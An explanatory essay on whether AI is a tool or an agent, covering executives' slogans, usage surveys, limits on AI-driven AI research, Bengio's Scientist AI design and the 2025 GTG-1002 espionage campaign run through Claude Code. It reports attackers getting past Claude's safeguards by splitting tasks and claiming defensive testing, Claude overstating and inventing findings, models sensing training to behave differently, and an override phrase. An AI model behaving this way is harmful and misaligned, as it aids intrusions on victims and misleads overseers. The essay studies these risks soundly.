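Altman had been calling AI a tool for years. Testifying to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he described GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as "a tool, not a creature" and said that people had a great deal of control over how they used it. That was a fair description of GPT-4 as most people used it, in a chatbot that answered and then waited, but it is a poor description of 10,000 agents working for four days. By contrast, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called AI an "alien mind" and hoped for a slowdown.

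In *Superagency* (2025), Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, and Greg Beato present an optimistic version of the amplifier idea. They expect AI to improve so many people's abilities that even those who never use it benefit, as a patient does when a doctor uses AI to make a better diagnosis. They call this superagency. The idea is Toyama's multiplier with the added assumption that people mostly have good intentions.

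Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began promising "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. He contrasted it with the plans of others in the industry, who he said wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. In a later, longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he asked whether a few institutions would control superintelligence or whether it would be "a tool that empowers everyone". Mion (2026) covered the essay on 10 August 2026 in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

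Zuckerberg uses "tool" to mean software that everybody has, however much it does by itself, whereas Karnofsky meant software that stops after displaying a plan. Zuckerberg expects safety to come from a balance of power among many users. That would help against the danger of a single company or government having a superintelligence of its own. It does little about misuse, because fraudsters would get the same tool as inventors like the Wright brothers, whom he recalls in his essay.

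In November 2025, Suleyman used the phrase "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, and he ruled out an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. Of these slogans, his comes closest to describing a design, because a buyer could check how much autonomy a Microsoft product has. Suleyman's boss, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, was vaguer. In a blog post at the end of 2025, he wrote about people equipped with "cognitive amplifier tools" and said he wanted AI to be a scaffolding for human potential instead of a substitute for it. He presented the idea as an update of Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind, but that comparison fits autonomous systems less well, because a cyclist steers the bicycle.

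### "Amplifier" as a survey finding

Google's DORA programme, which studies how software teams work, concluded in *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that AI is mainly an amplifier, which magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. The report drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in summer 2025 and more than 100 hours of qualitative data, including interviews. Nine in ten respondents used AI at work. Over 80 per cent thought it had made them more productive, but 30 per cent had little or no trust in the code it produced.

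A simplified formula shows how this differs from saying that AI helps. Let A be how much a team uses AI, Q how well the team is run, and y its results:

y = bA + cQ + dAQ

One more unit of AI then changes the results by b + dQ. DORA claims that d is positive, so AI helps better-run teams more, and that AI can even harm the worst-run teams. If AI helped every team equally, d would be zero. With invented values of b = −1 and d = 0.5, one more unit of AI lowers the results of a team with Q = 1 by half a point and raises those of a team with Q = 4 by a full point. DORA found a similar pattern for attention to users. Teams that concentrated on what users needed did better with more AI, while teams that didn't could do worse. Across the whole sample, heavier use of AI was associated with more software delivered and with less stable delivery, meaning that more changes failed or needed fixing.

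A survey can show that these things occur together and that the pattern differs between kinds of team, but it is much weaker evidence about cause. A well-run company may get more out of AI, or its contented employees may rate everything more favourably, including AI. Self-reports about AI are also unreliable. In 2025, METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had reduced their time by about 20 per cent. The tools have improved a lot since, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

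Google also sells AI coding tools, so it benefits from telling companies that AI will help them if they fix their organisation. Still, an advertisement probably wouldn't have mentioned the unstable delivery. The executives who call AI an amplifier don't mention any case like the badly run team, where AI amplifies existing problems.

### What people do with the products

Researchers could test Amodei's claim that the companies' products don't differ materially if the companies published comparable usage data. Anthropic publishes the most. For its *Economic Index* reports, Claude sorts samples of conversations into types. Conversations count as automation when the user hands over a task or only reports errors back until the result works, and as augmentation when the user refines the work with Claude, learns something or has their own work checked.

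In November 2025, 52 per cent of conversations in Claude's consumer app were augmentation, in which the user works with the model, and 45 per cent were automation, in which the model does the work in the user's place. In August automation had been slightly ahead, by 49 per cent to 47. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, automation was at 77 per cent in the August data. These figures are a year older than the dispute, and agents have spread since. They also count every conversation equally, whether the user spent an hour polishing a poem or ordered the rewrite of a payment system.

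*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI economists and academic colleagues, reports a similar analysis. About 49 per cent of messages were "asking", 40 per cent were "doing", where the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and the rest were neither. Among messages about work, "doing" rose to 56 per cent. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's automation figure because the categories differ. Someone who asks for a draft email, reads it and changes half of it is "doing" in OpenAI's scheme and may well be augmenting in Anthropic's.

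Whether people check what an agent does bears more directly on safety. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before many of its actions unless the user tells it to stop asking. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

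Anthropic's explanation was that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch, intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and watching may be the better use of their attention. But people interrupt only for problems they notice. The top 0.1 per cent of turns, the longest stretches of unbroken work, lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

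Step-by-step approval may not have been much of a safeguard anyway. In March 2026, when Anthropic introduced a Claude Code mode in which a second AI system makes some approval decisions for users, it reported that users had approved 93 per cent of the requests they saw. Perhaps nearly all the requests were harmless, or perhaps users had stopped reading them, which would be automation bias. Anthropic talks more than any other company about the dangers of autonomy, yet it was making its product more autonomous because customers found approving requests tedious. This reflects poorly on Anthropic, but it supports Amodei's claim that the companies are doing much the same.

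### What the slogans are for

AI companies aim some of this language at workers. Altman told the senators in 2023 that GPT-4 was good at tasks, not jobs. Zuckerberg now writes that "invention, not automation" will be superintelligence's greatest contribution. Neither statement means that jobs are safe, since tools can replace workers too. In Abu Dhabi, Altman said AI could do "a lot of parts" of many white-collar jobs. Amodei's post was less soothing but more useful to a worried employee, because he said it might make sense to slow or even stop some deployments to give people time to adapt.

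The language also has a commercial use. Altman's speech followed agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi on energy, education, investment and government, including a deal with the state oil company Adnoc. A government about to put a foreign company's AI into its energy industry will want to hear that people stay in control. Amodei had a commercial interest too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, noted that Anthropic had gone public the week before and that its shares dipped below their listing-day price on the day he posted.

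Zuckerberg has argued that the commercial motive behind this promise makes it credible. In Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*, he said that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask", so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind. He has a point about intent alignment, because customers notice when an assistant cancels the wrong appointment and can switch to another assistant. But a company benefits just as much when its assistant obeys a fraudster, and customers can respond to a failure only after they find out about it.

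AI companies also use this language with politicians. Altman used the phrase "tool, not a creature" when testifying to legislators who were considering how to regulate his company. By 2026 the mood had worsened, and Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated with talk of handing over decisions to AI because they feared it would feed a public backlash. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, had cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

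Calling a product a tool also suggests that its user is to blame for what it does, a legal defence that later came up over the Grok image scandal. Zuckerberg relied on nearly the opposite idea when he rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. According to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said that AI companies already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Liability can motivate the companies only if courts don't hold the user solely responsible for that harm.

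A company could also mean the word as a commitment about design, which would require it to give something up, such as a feature, a customer or some speed. Altman gave a possible example in September, in the statement declaring OpenAI "unapologetically on Team Humanity". The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman accepted that such measures slow progress. That is a real sacrifice, but it concerns how OpenAI trains its models, and a company can still release a carefully trained model as an agent that never asks permission.

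### Limits on AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, is the subject on which the companies have come closest to specific commitments. All three companies in the dispute have said something about where they would stop. It is also a hard test of the idea of AI as a tool, because the company itself is the user.

| Company | Stated limit | Stated practice or aim | What remains unclear |
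|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reporting its progress doesn't mean it intends to pursue "full" self-improvement | Building an automated AI researcher | How far short of "full" it would stop |
| Meta | Most computing power should go to serving people | Delayed its Muse agent for months to work on safety | What it does with the rest |
| Anthropic | Doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding | Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026 | What counts as meaningful |

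OpenAI has published the most detail about its agents' progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said in September that the company aims to safely build an automated AI researcher. The November edition estimated that agents working without help succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents managed 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* added that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

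So people still had plenty to do at OpenAI in October, mostly because the agents weren't good enough to work without them. A limit, by contrast, would keep people involved even after the agents became good enough. OpenAI had included such a limit in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Under those rules, a model that could fully automate AI research would be at the "critical" level, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

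Meta's limit concerns computing power. Zuckerberg wants companies to commit the "significant majority" of it to serving people, which Wang restated in November as the "vast majority". Outsiders could easily audit either commitment if they could see the accounts, but both limit only the share of computing power used for other purposes, not the amount. If Meta uses 80 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and keeps that share while building five times as much, the power left for everything else also grows fivefold. It is also unclear whether an internal coding agent would count as serving people. Wang has called racing towards self-improvement one of the riskiest ways to lose control of powerful models, so he presumably wants the pledge to change more than how companies classify their computing.

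Anthropic's statement is the most direct about the danger, and Anthropic has also moved closest to that danger in practice. In June, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and warned that full self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Human researchers were still in control, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

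Ball thinks the alarm over such findings confuses weak recursion with strong recursion. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, again giving his own views, he called recursion weak when a technology is an important input to making more of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron. He called it strong when a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. He would like laws against letting AI do this without practical human control, but he saw almost no evidence that it was happening. METR had measured progress on "well-specified tasks", and Ball suspected that the people specifying them were mostly Anthropic's researchers, following goals set by its managers.

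On that definition, all three companies practise weak recursion and say they don't want uncontrolled strong recursion. The distinction is useful, and it depends on who sets the goal and chooses the steps. But Ball's other essay explains how a company could move gradually from weak to strong recursion. If people are the slowest part of AI research, each company has a reason to let the agents specify a few more of the tasks, and no single step need look like a handover. Ball works for a company with an interest in the milder reading, though he also supports putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, who might notice the shift.

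Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress due to AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. The company said it was considering changes to its safety policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, and might fail to recognise the next one in time.

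## Scientist AI and other designs without goals of their own

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed a design that would limit what engineers can build, which most of the companies' slogans do not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about what happens next. Karnofsky's tool would have searched for the best action and displayed it, whereas Scientist AI would rank actions only if someone asked how likely each one was to work.

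The proposal divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but have none. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning. Bengio and his colleagues think an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should remove most of that danger. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only possible action would be to return probabilities.

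### A world model and an inference machine

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions. Both are Bayesian, which means they spread belief over every theory that fits, in proportion to

2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

where L is the length of the theory in bits. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so short theories have an advantage. The answer to a question is the average of what the theories predict, weighted in this way.

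An invented example shows why this might be safer. Two theories explain the data on a new drug equally well, but one takes 100 bits to state and the other 102, so their weights are 80 and 20 per cent. Under the shorter theory, the drug has a 1 per cent chance of causing liver failure, and under the longer one it has a 50 per cent chance. The weighted average is 10.8 per cent. A system that had settled on the shorter theory would report 1 per cent. Ordinary training often allows this because it doesn't penalise a system for relying entirely on one good explanation.

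No computer can list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, because their training objective has only one best solution, the correct probability. They acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

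The system would also need data that separates facts from claims. People lie, boast and beg for their lives in writing, and a language model that learns to continue such text may learn to imitate the motives behind it. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop an alternative, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a sorting step called contextualisation, which labels measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs as facts. It labels everything else as something that somebody said, and the system has to estimate whether it was true. For example, a robot's plea in a novel is recorded as a plea that a novelist wrote.

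A formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets out what this sorting must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. That is a large gap, since the rest of the argument depends on the sorting having worked.

### From question to answer

In an example from LawZero, a user enters the claim that carrying out steps X, Y and Z will make five grams or more of a deadly toxin. The part of the system that answers questions, which LawZero now calls the predictor, can respond immediately from its neural network. It can also work more slowly, with a component called the Explainer proposing intermediate statements, such as that step X yields a certain compound. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over several chains of these statements. In the example, it arrives at a probability of 55 per cent.

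The user doesn't see that number yet. A layer of ordinary code, the scaffold, first uses the predictor to estimate how likely it is that some harm on the designers' list would occur if the user received the answer, and how likely if the user received nothing. The first estimate is 30 per cent. LawZero considers this far too high where a toxin is involved, so the scaffold returns the word "noprediction".

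LawZero leaves out the risk of harm if no answer is given, although the rule depends on it. The 2026 paper compares the risks with and without the answer by their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the risk from 10 to 30 per cent, the log-odds rise by 1.35. If the risk is 30 per cent either way, the increase is zero and the user gets the answer. The measure is strict about small risks, since going from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3. But people still have to choose the threshold and list the harms, and the check will ignore any loss that nobody listed, as in Yudkowsky's music collection example.

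The same check could supervise an agent. When the agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the scaffold blocks the action if that chance is too high. Averaging over theories helps here too, because the check can reject an action that is dangerous under only one plausible reading of a safety rule. The check also runs at machine speed, which avoids much of the delay that led Gwern to expect companies to drop human approval. However, Bengio thinks the predictor has to be at least as capable as the agent.

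### Training without a stake in the outcome

LawZero imagines a Brazilian footballer who has to predict the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. If developers reward a predictor when its forecasts come true, it might similarly learn to make forecasts that it can cause to come true.

The remedy is a rule called consequence-invariance, which says that training may depend only on a fixed set of data, never on what happened after the system gave an answer. Developers can't even choose between two versions by comparing how accurate each one's predictions were after release. This rules out the method YouTube adopted for its recommendations.

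To argue that the result would be safe, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they satisfy the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, both invented values, the risk would be at most one in a million.

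They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many false reassurances that fit together. Suppose a plot needs 20 wrong safety judgements and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of arising by accident. The chance of all 20 is 1 in 10^20. But errors often occur together, and a single gap in the chemistry data could make all 20 judgements wrong. The bound doesn't cover this case because it measures safety against what the data could reveal, and the authors leave open whether the data would reveal the relevant hazards.

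C is the more doubtful quantity. The authors argue that training shouldn't favour dangerous predictors if it doesn't depend on the consequences of their answers. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. If training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors by at most C, the final share is at most C times the initial one, almost by definition. Someone who thinks that training very capable predictors tends to create goal-seeking processes inside them will say that C is huge. The authors reply that such a process would have to show up in the Explainer's reasoning or in a pattern of errors that training penalises, but they admit that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. Experiments would do more than another proof to settle how large C is.

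### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero had not reported such experiments by late November 2026. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the formal argument in July and proposed tests of the argument's assumptions. LawZero's November list of publications included no test of a Scientist AI, but it also omitted the July paper, so it may have been out of date.

The only experiment on the list used other developers' models. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on eight language models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed each model's internal activity during one sentence, either by switching part of it off, called dropout, or by adding random noise. All eight models could identify the disturbed sentence, often perfectly, and most could learn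 from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart. Because developers sometimes use dropout in training, a model might be able to notice that it is in training and behave differently. This supports LawZero's worry about existing models but doesn't test its alternative.

LawZero is growing quickly. In July it had about 40 staff and hadn't decided what its eventual product would be (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). That month the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing power for training and evaluating core parts of the system (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will also pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

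LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models. Under the 2025 plan, LawZero would build the first version by adapting another developer's leading model. Only a later system, trained from scratch, would avoid learning to imitate people, so the first guardrail may share some of the tendencies it is meant to detect.

In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio said that LawZero had moved further towards short-term goals because he now expected things to go wrong sooner. He compared today's models to drivers who slow down only near speed detectors, and a better kind of AI to a driver who believes God is always watching. That driver still wants to get somewhere, so the comparison suits a well-behaved agent better than a disinterested predictor. LawZero said in July that its current research was heading towards agents.

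### Limits on autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would restrict combinations of abilities by law. His institute is one of LawZero's backers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is extremely capable but narrow and passive. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot is general but acts only when prompted. Aguirre would let companies build all of these, which he calls tool AI, but not systems with high levels of all three properties.

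His proposals include a legal cap on computing power of 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations per second to run it. Developers who combine the three properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they weren't careless. Safer designs would get lighter treatment.

Autonomy is the easiest of the three to add later, because a capable chatbot already has the other two and takes little work to turn into an agent. The cap on computing power helps because it applies to a model whether the developer labels it a tool or an agent. But as training methods improve, the same computing power yields a more capable model, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. Microsoft also rules out a high degree of autonomy for its "humanist superintelligence", but this is only a company's promise.

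Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, proposed a five-level scale of autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). The table illustrates the scale with an invented online shop.

| Level | What the model controls | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a complaint for a clerk |
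| Router | Which preset path the program follows | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Issues a refund of an amount it picks |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Checks the order, emails the courier, pays the refund |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writing and running new code | Writes a program that reprocesses a year of refunds |

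Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks grow as users give up control. An error by a model with little autonomy produces a wrong sentence, but in a more autonomous system it carries over into later steps. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and any error spoils the result, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Outsiders can also hijack an agent and make it send them private files. Mitchell and colleagues accept partly autonomous systems but oppose those that can write and run code beyond preset limits, because such systems could override human control.

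They reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, so they identified ways for risk to rise but did not measure how fast it does. The scale also records who directs the program but not what the program can reach. A top-level agent on a sealed test computer may be less dangerous than a tool call that can pay out a million pounds. Most coding agents write and run new code, which puts them at the top of the table, but a coding agent inside a well-built sandbox escapes the ban because it stays within preset limits.

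### Advisers and negotiators

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, objects to autonomous agents even when they do exactly what their owners want. In "Two models for agentic AI", an article in Gulf Times, he prefers "AI as adviser", which gives people tailored recommendations and leaves the decisions to them. He thinks that people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and that autonomous agents would automate more jobs.

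His most original argument is about bargaining. Suppose a part costs a supplier £80 to make and is worth £100 to a manufacturer. Any price in between benefits both, and human negotiators usually settle on one, partly because few people have the nerve to refuse every compromise. An AI agent can refuse indefinitely. If the manufacturer's agent will never pay more than £81, a human selling for a supplier with no other customer may have to accept that price. If the supplier then gets an agent that will never take less than £99, there is no sale and the two firms lose the £20 they could have shared.

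An adviser might recommend the same tactics, but a person would still have to carry them out, and might relent. This argument for keeping people involved is unusual because it depends more on their reluctance than on their judgement. It is less convincing for large companies, which can already order their buyers to follow a formula. An agent also doesn't have to be stubborn, since an owner who keeps losing sales has a reason to reprogram it.

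### Four objections

A short program can turn Scientist AI into an agent. It lists some actions, gets the model's estimate of how likely each is to achieve a goal, carries out the most promising one, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. Bengio and his colleagues described much the same loop in 2025 and warned that users might build it unintentionally. They proposed that the guardrail refuse dangerous requests, backed by security measures and laws. By 2026 their plan included such loops, with any agency confined to scaffold code that auditors can read.

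That would be an improvement on a language-model agent, whose goals nobody can read from its billions of numbers. But an auditor who read the short program above would learn very little about which actions would score highest, and those actions could include the terrible solutions Bostrom feared. The 2026 safety argument covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it for later work.

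Answers can also change what they describe. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing if the system publishes a forecast of 2 per cent, because depositors stay calm. If the system publishes 90 per cent instead, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate, so requiring the system to be honest doesn't determine which one it publishes.

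In 2025 the authors suggested asking about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This avoids the problem but can give the wrong answer for the real bank. In 2026 they proposed predicting the effects of each possible forecast and letting the scaffold choose among the accurate ones using explicit safety criteria. The scaffold would presumably publish the 2 per cent forecast. This reintroduces a preference about outcomes, but one that people have written down and others can inspect.

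A system that answers questions neutrally will also answer people who want to do harm. LawZero concedes that training without goals "does not thereby produce a saint", and the 2025 paper mentions bioweapons and election propaganda as possible misuses. The main response to this risk is again the guardrail. LawZero also expects some familiar prompt tricks to fail, because the predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words rather than as a command.

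Hostile users can also split a project into harmless-looking questions, much as the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude, and each answer may add too little risk to cross the threshold. The predictor keeps no memory between questions. This makes it harder for the predictor to pursue a hidden plan, but it also makes a user's hidden plan harder to detect, so the scaffold would have to keep the records. The formal argument does not cover deliberate misuse, and Bengio has said that even a safe method could cause harm in the wrong hands and so needs strong governance, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

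Finally, competitors can build agents anyway. Bengio told TIME that we don't need agents to get the benefits of AI. He hopes to show that his method works and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. The 2025 paper adds that countries could agree on limits more easily if they could get many of the benefits without agents. AI without agents would suit medical research, where a probability can be very useful, but not customers who want AI to write their software and book their flights. The guardrail is more promising, because a company could adopt it without giving up agents. The company would still have to buy the guardrail and leave it on when it blocked something profitable.

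### Safety as the work of institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider decisions like these central to safety. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people can keep AI under control as a tool without a technical breakthrough. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it. This would give employers, insurers and regulators time to set limits.

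Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model safe by itself, because the model often lacks the relevant facts. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster. Email filters and banks can detect more of what happens next, so their essay assigns much of the defence to them. For systems that act, they recommend measures already used in other industries, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving software only the permissions it needs. On this view, an agent with few permissions and a good cut-off may be safer than a predictor that anyone can question without supervision.

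They also answer the point about competition. Careless companies can lose customers and face regulators, and the essay cites driverless cars, where firms with poor safety records fell behind. But a car crash is public and usually has an obvious cause, while a subtle flaw in an agent's code may stay hidden for months, and by then the company responsible may dominate the market.

Their timetable looks least likely to hold inside the AI companies. A hospital may need years to adopt a new system, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. An AI company that uses its own system also decides how much to check it, so an outside institution has little chance to intervene unless the company lets it in.

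## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts it could identify and warned the organisations affected. In November it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Most of the evidence is in Anthropic's own logs, so outsiders have had to rely on the company's account of how people misused its product.

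### What the people did and what Claude did

The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic could confirm only "a handful" of successful intrusions, according to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

People chose the targets and built a program that passed Claude small technical tasks that looked innocent individually. They also told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in where it could and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of this tactical work. In a shorter summary, Anthropic put the number of important human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per campaign.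 These decisions included whether to move from surveying a system to breaking in, and which data to take.

In one sequence that Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. If every job took Claude three hours and needed six minutes of review, one person could keep about 30 jobs going at once.

Claude's mistakes held the attackers back. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims before relying on them. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But Anthropic's honest customers want the company to fix these same faults, and fixing them would also make Claude more useful to attackers.

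### Doubts about the evidence

China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the claim as an "accusation made without evidence", according to The Debrief. Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution but didn't publish its reasons, name the victims, or list technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own systems. The Debrief suggested that detailed logs could help copycats and complicate police work, which is a fair reason to withhold some of this information but probably not all of it. Anthropic's next major report on misuse, in September 2026, did list such traces for several other cases.

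Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence, The Stack reported. Anthropic does have something to gain, since reports that its model is dangerous also suggest that it is capable. But if Anthropic had invented the story for publicity, it probably would not have added that its safeguards had failed and its model had produced false information.

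Other critics accepted that the attack had happened but doubted that it was "autonomous". SecureWorld quoted Michal Wozniak, an independent researcher, who called it "fancy automation, nothing else". One of Anthropic's corrections supports his view. The company first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then changed this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. No person types that fast, but ordinary scanning software sends requests much faster without any intelligence, so we can tell little from the speed about whether Claude or its human operators made the decisions.

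The figure of 80 to 90 per cent may also be too high, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. If the attackers spent weeks choosing targets, building their program and checking results on other computers, Anthropic would have missed much of that work and overestimated Claude's share. Security experts and Anthropic itself told CyberScoop that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

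### An amplifier and an agent at once

Even if the sceptics are right that Claude did only half the work, it was still an agent, because it chose many of its own steps, and an amplifier, because the attackers set the goal. GTG-1002 is therefore evidence against sorting systems into tools that serve people and agents that act by themselves.

The campaign also shows that a person in the loop is a safeguard only against harm that person doesn't want. Karnofsky wanted a person to review each plan before it was carried out, because that person would reject a bad one. GTG-1002's operators had that role several times per campaign, and each time their approval allowed the harm to go ahead.

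Autonomy still mattered, because it saved labour. If Claude had only given advice, the same people would have had to carry out every step themselves, and would presumably have attacked fewer organisations. Keeping AI to the role of a tool can therefore limit misuse, even though it doesn't change the user's intentions. That limit helps most against attackers who are short of staff. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, partly because anyone can now download similar software. People still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what some attackers can do but not how common such attacks are.

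### How much AI adds to harmful intent

Nobody knows what GTG-1002 would have managed without Claude, so none of this measures uplift. A skilled state group might have broken into the same handful of organisations by using more people. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, and the best attempt so far comes from biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks that model a workflow with both medical and dangerous uses. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers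 that normally block dangerous requests. The trial was far larger than earlier ones, some of which had only eight to ten participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of novices working only on computers.

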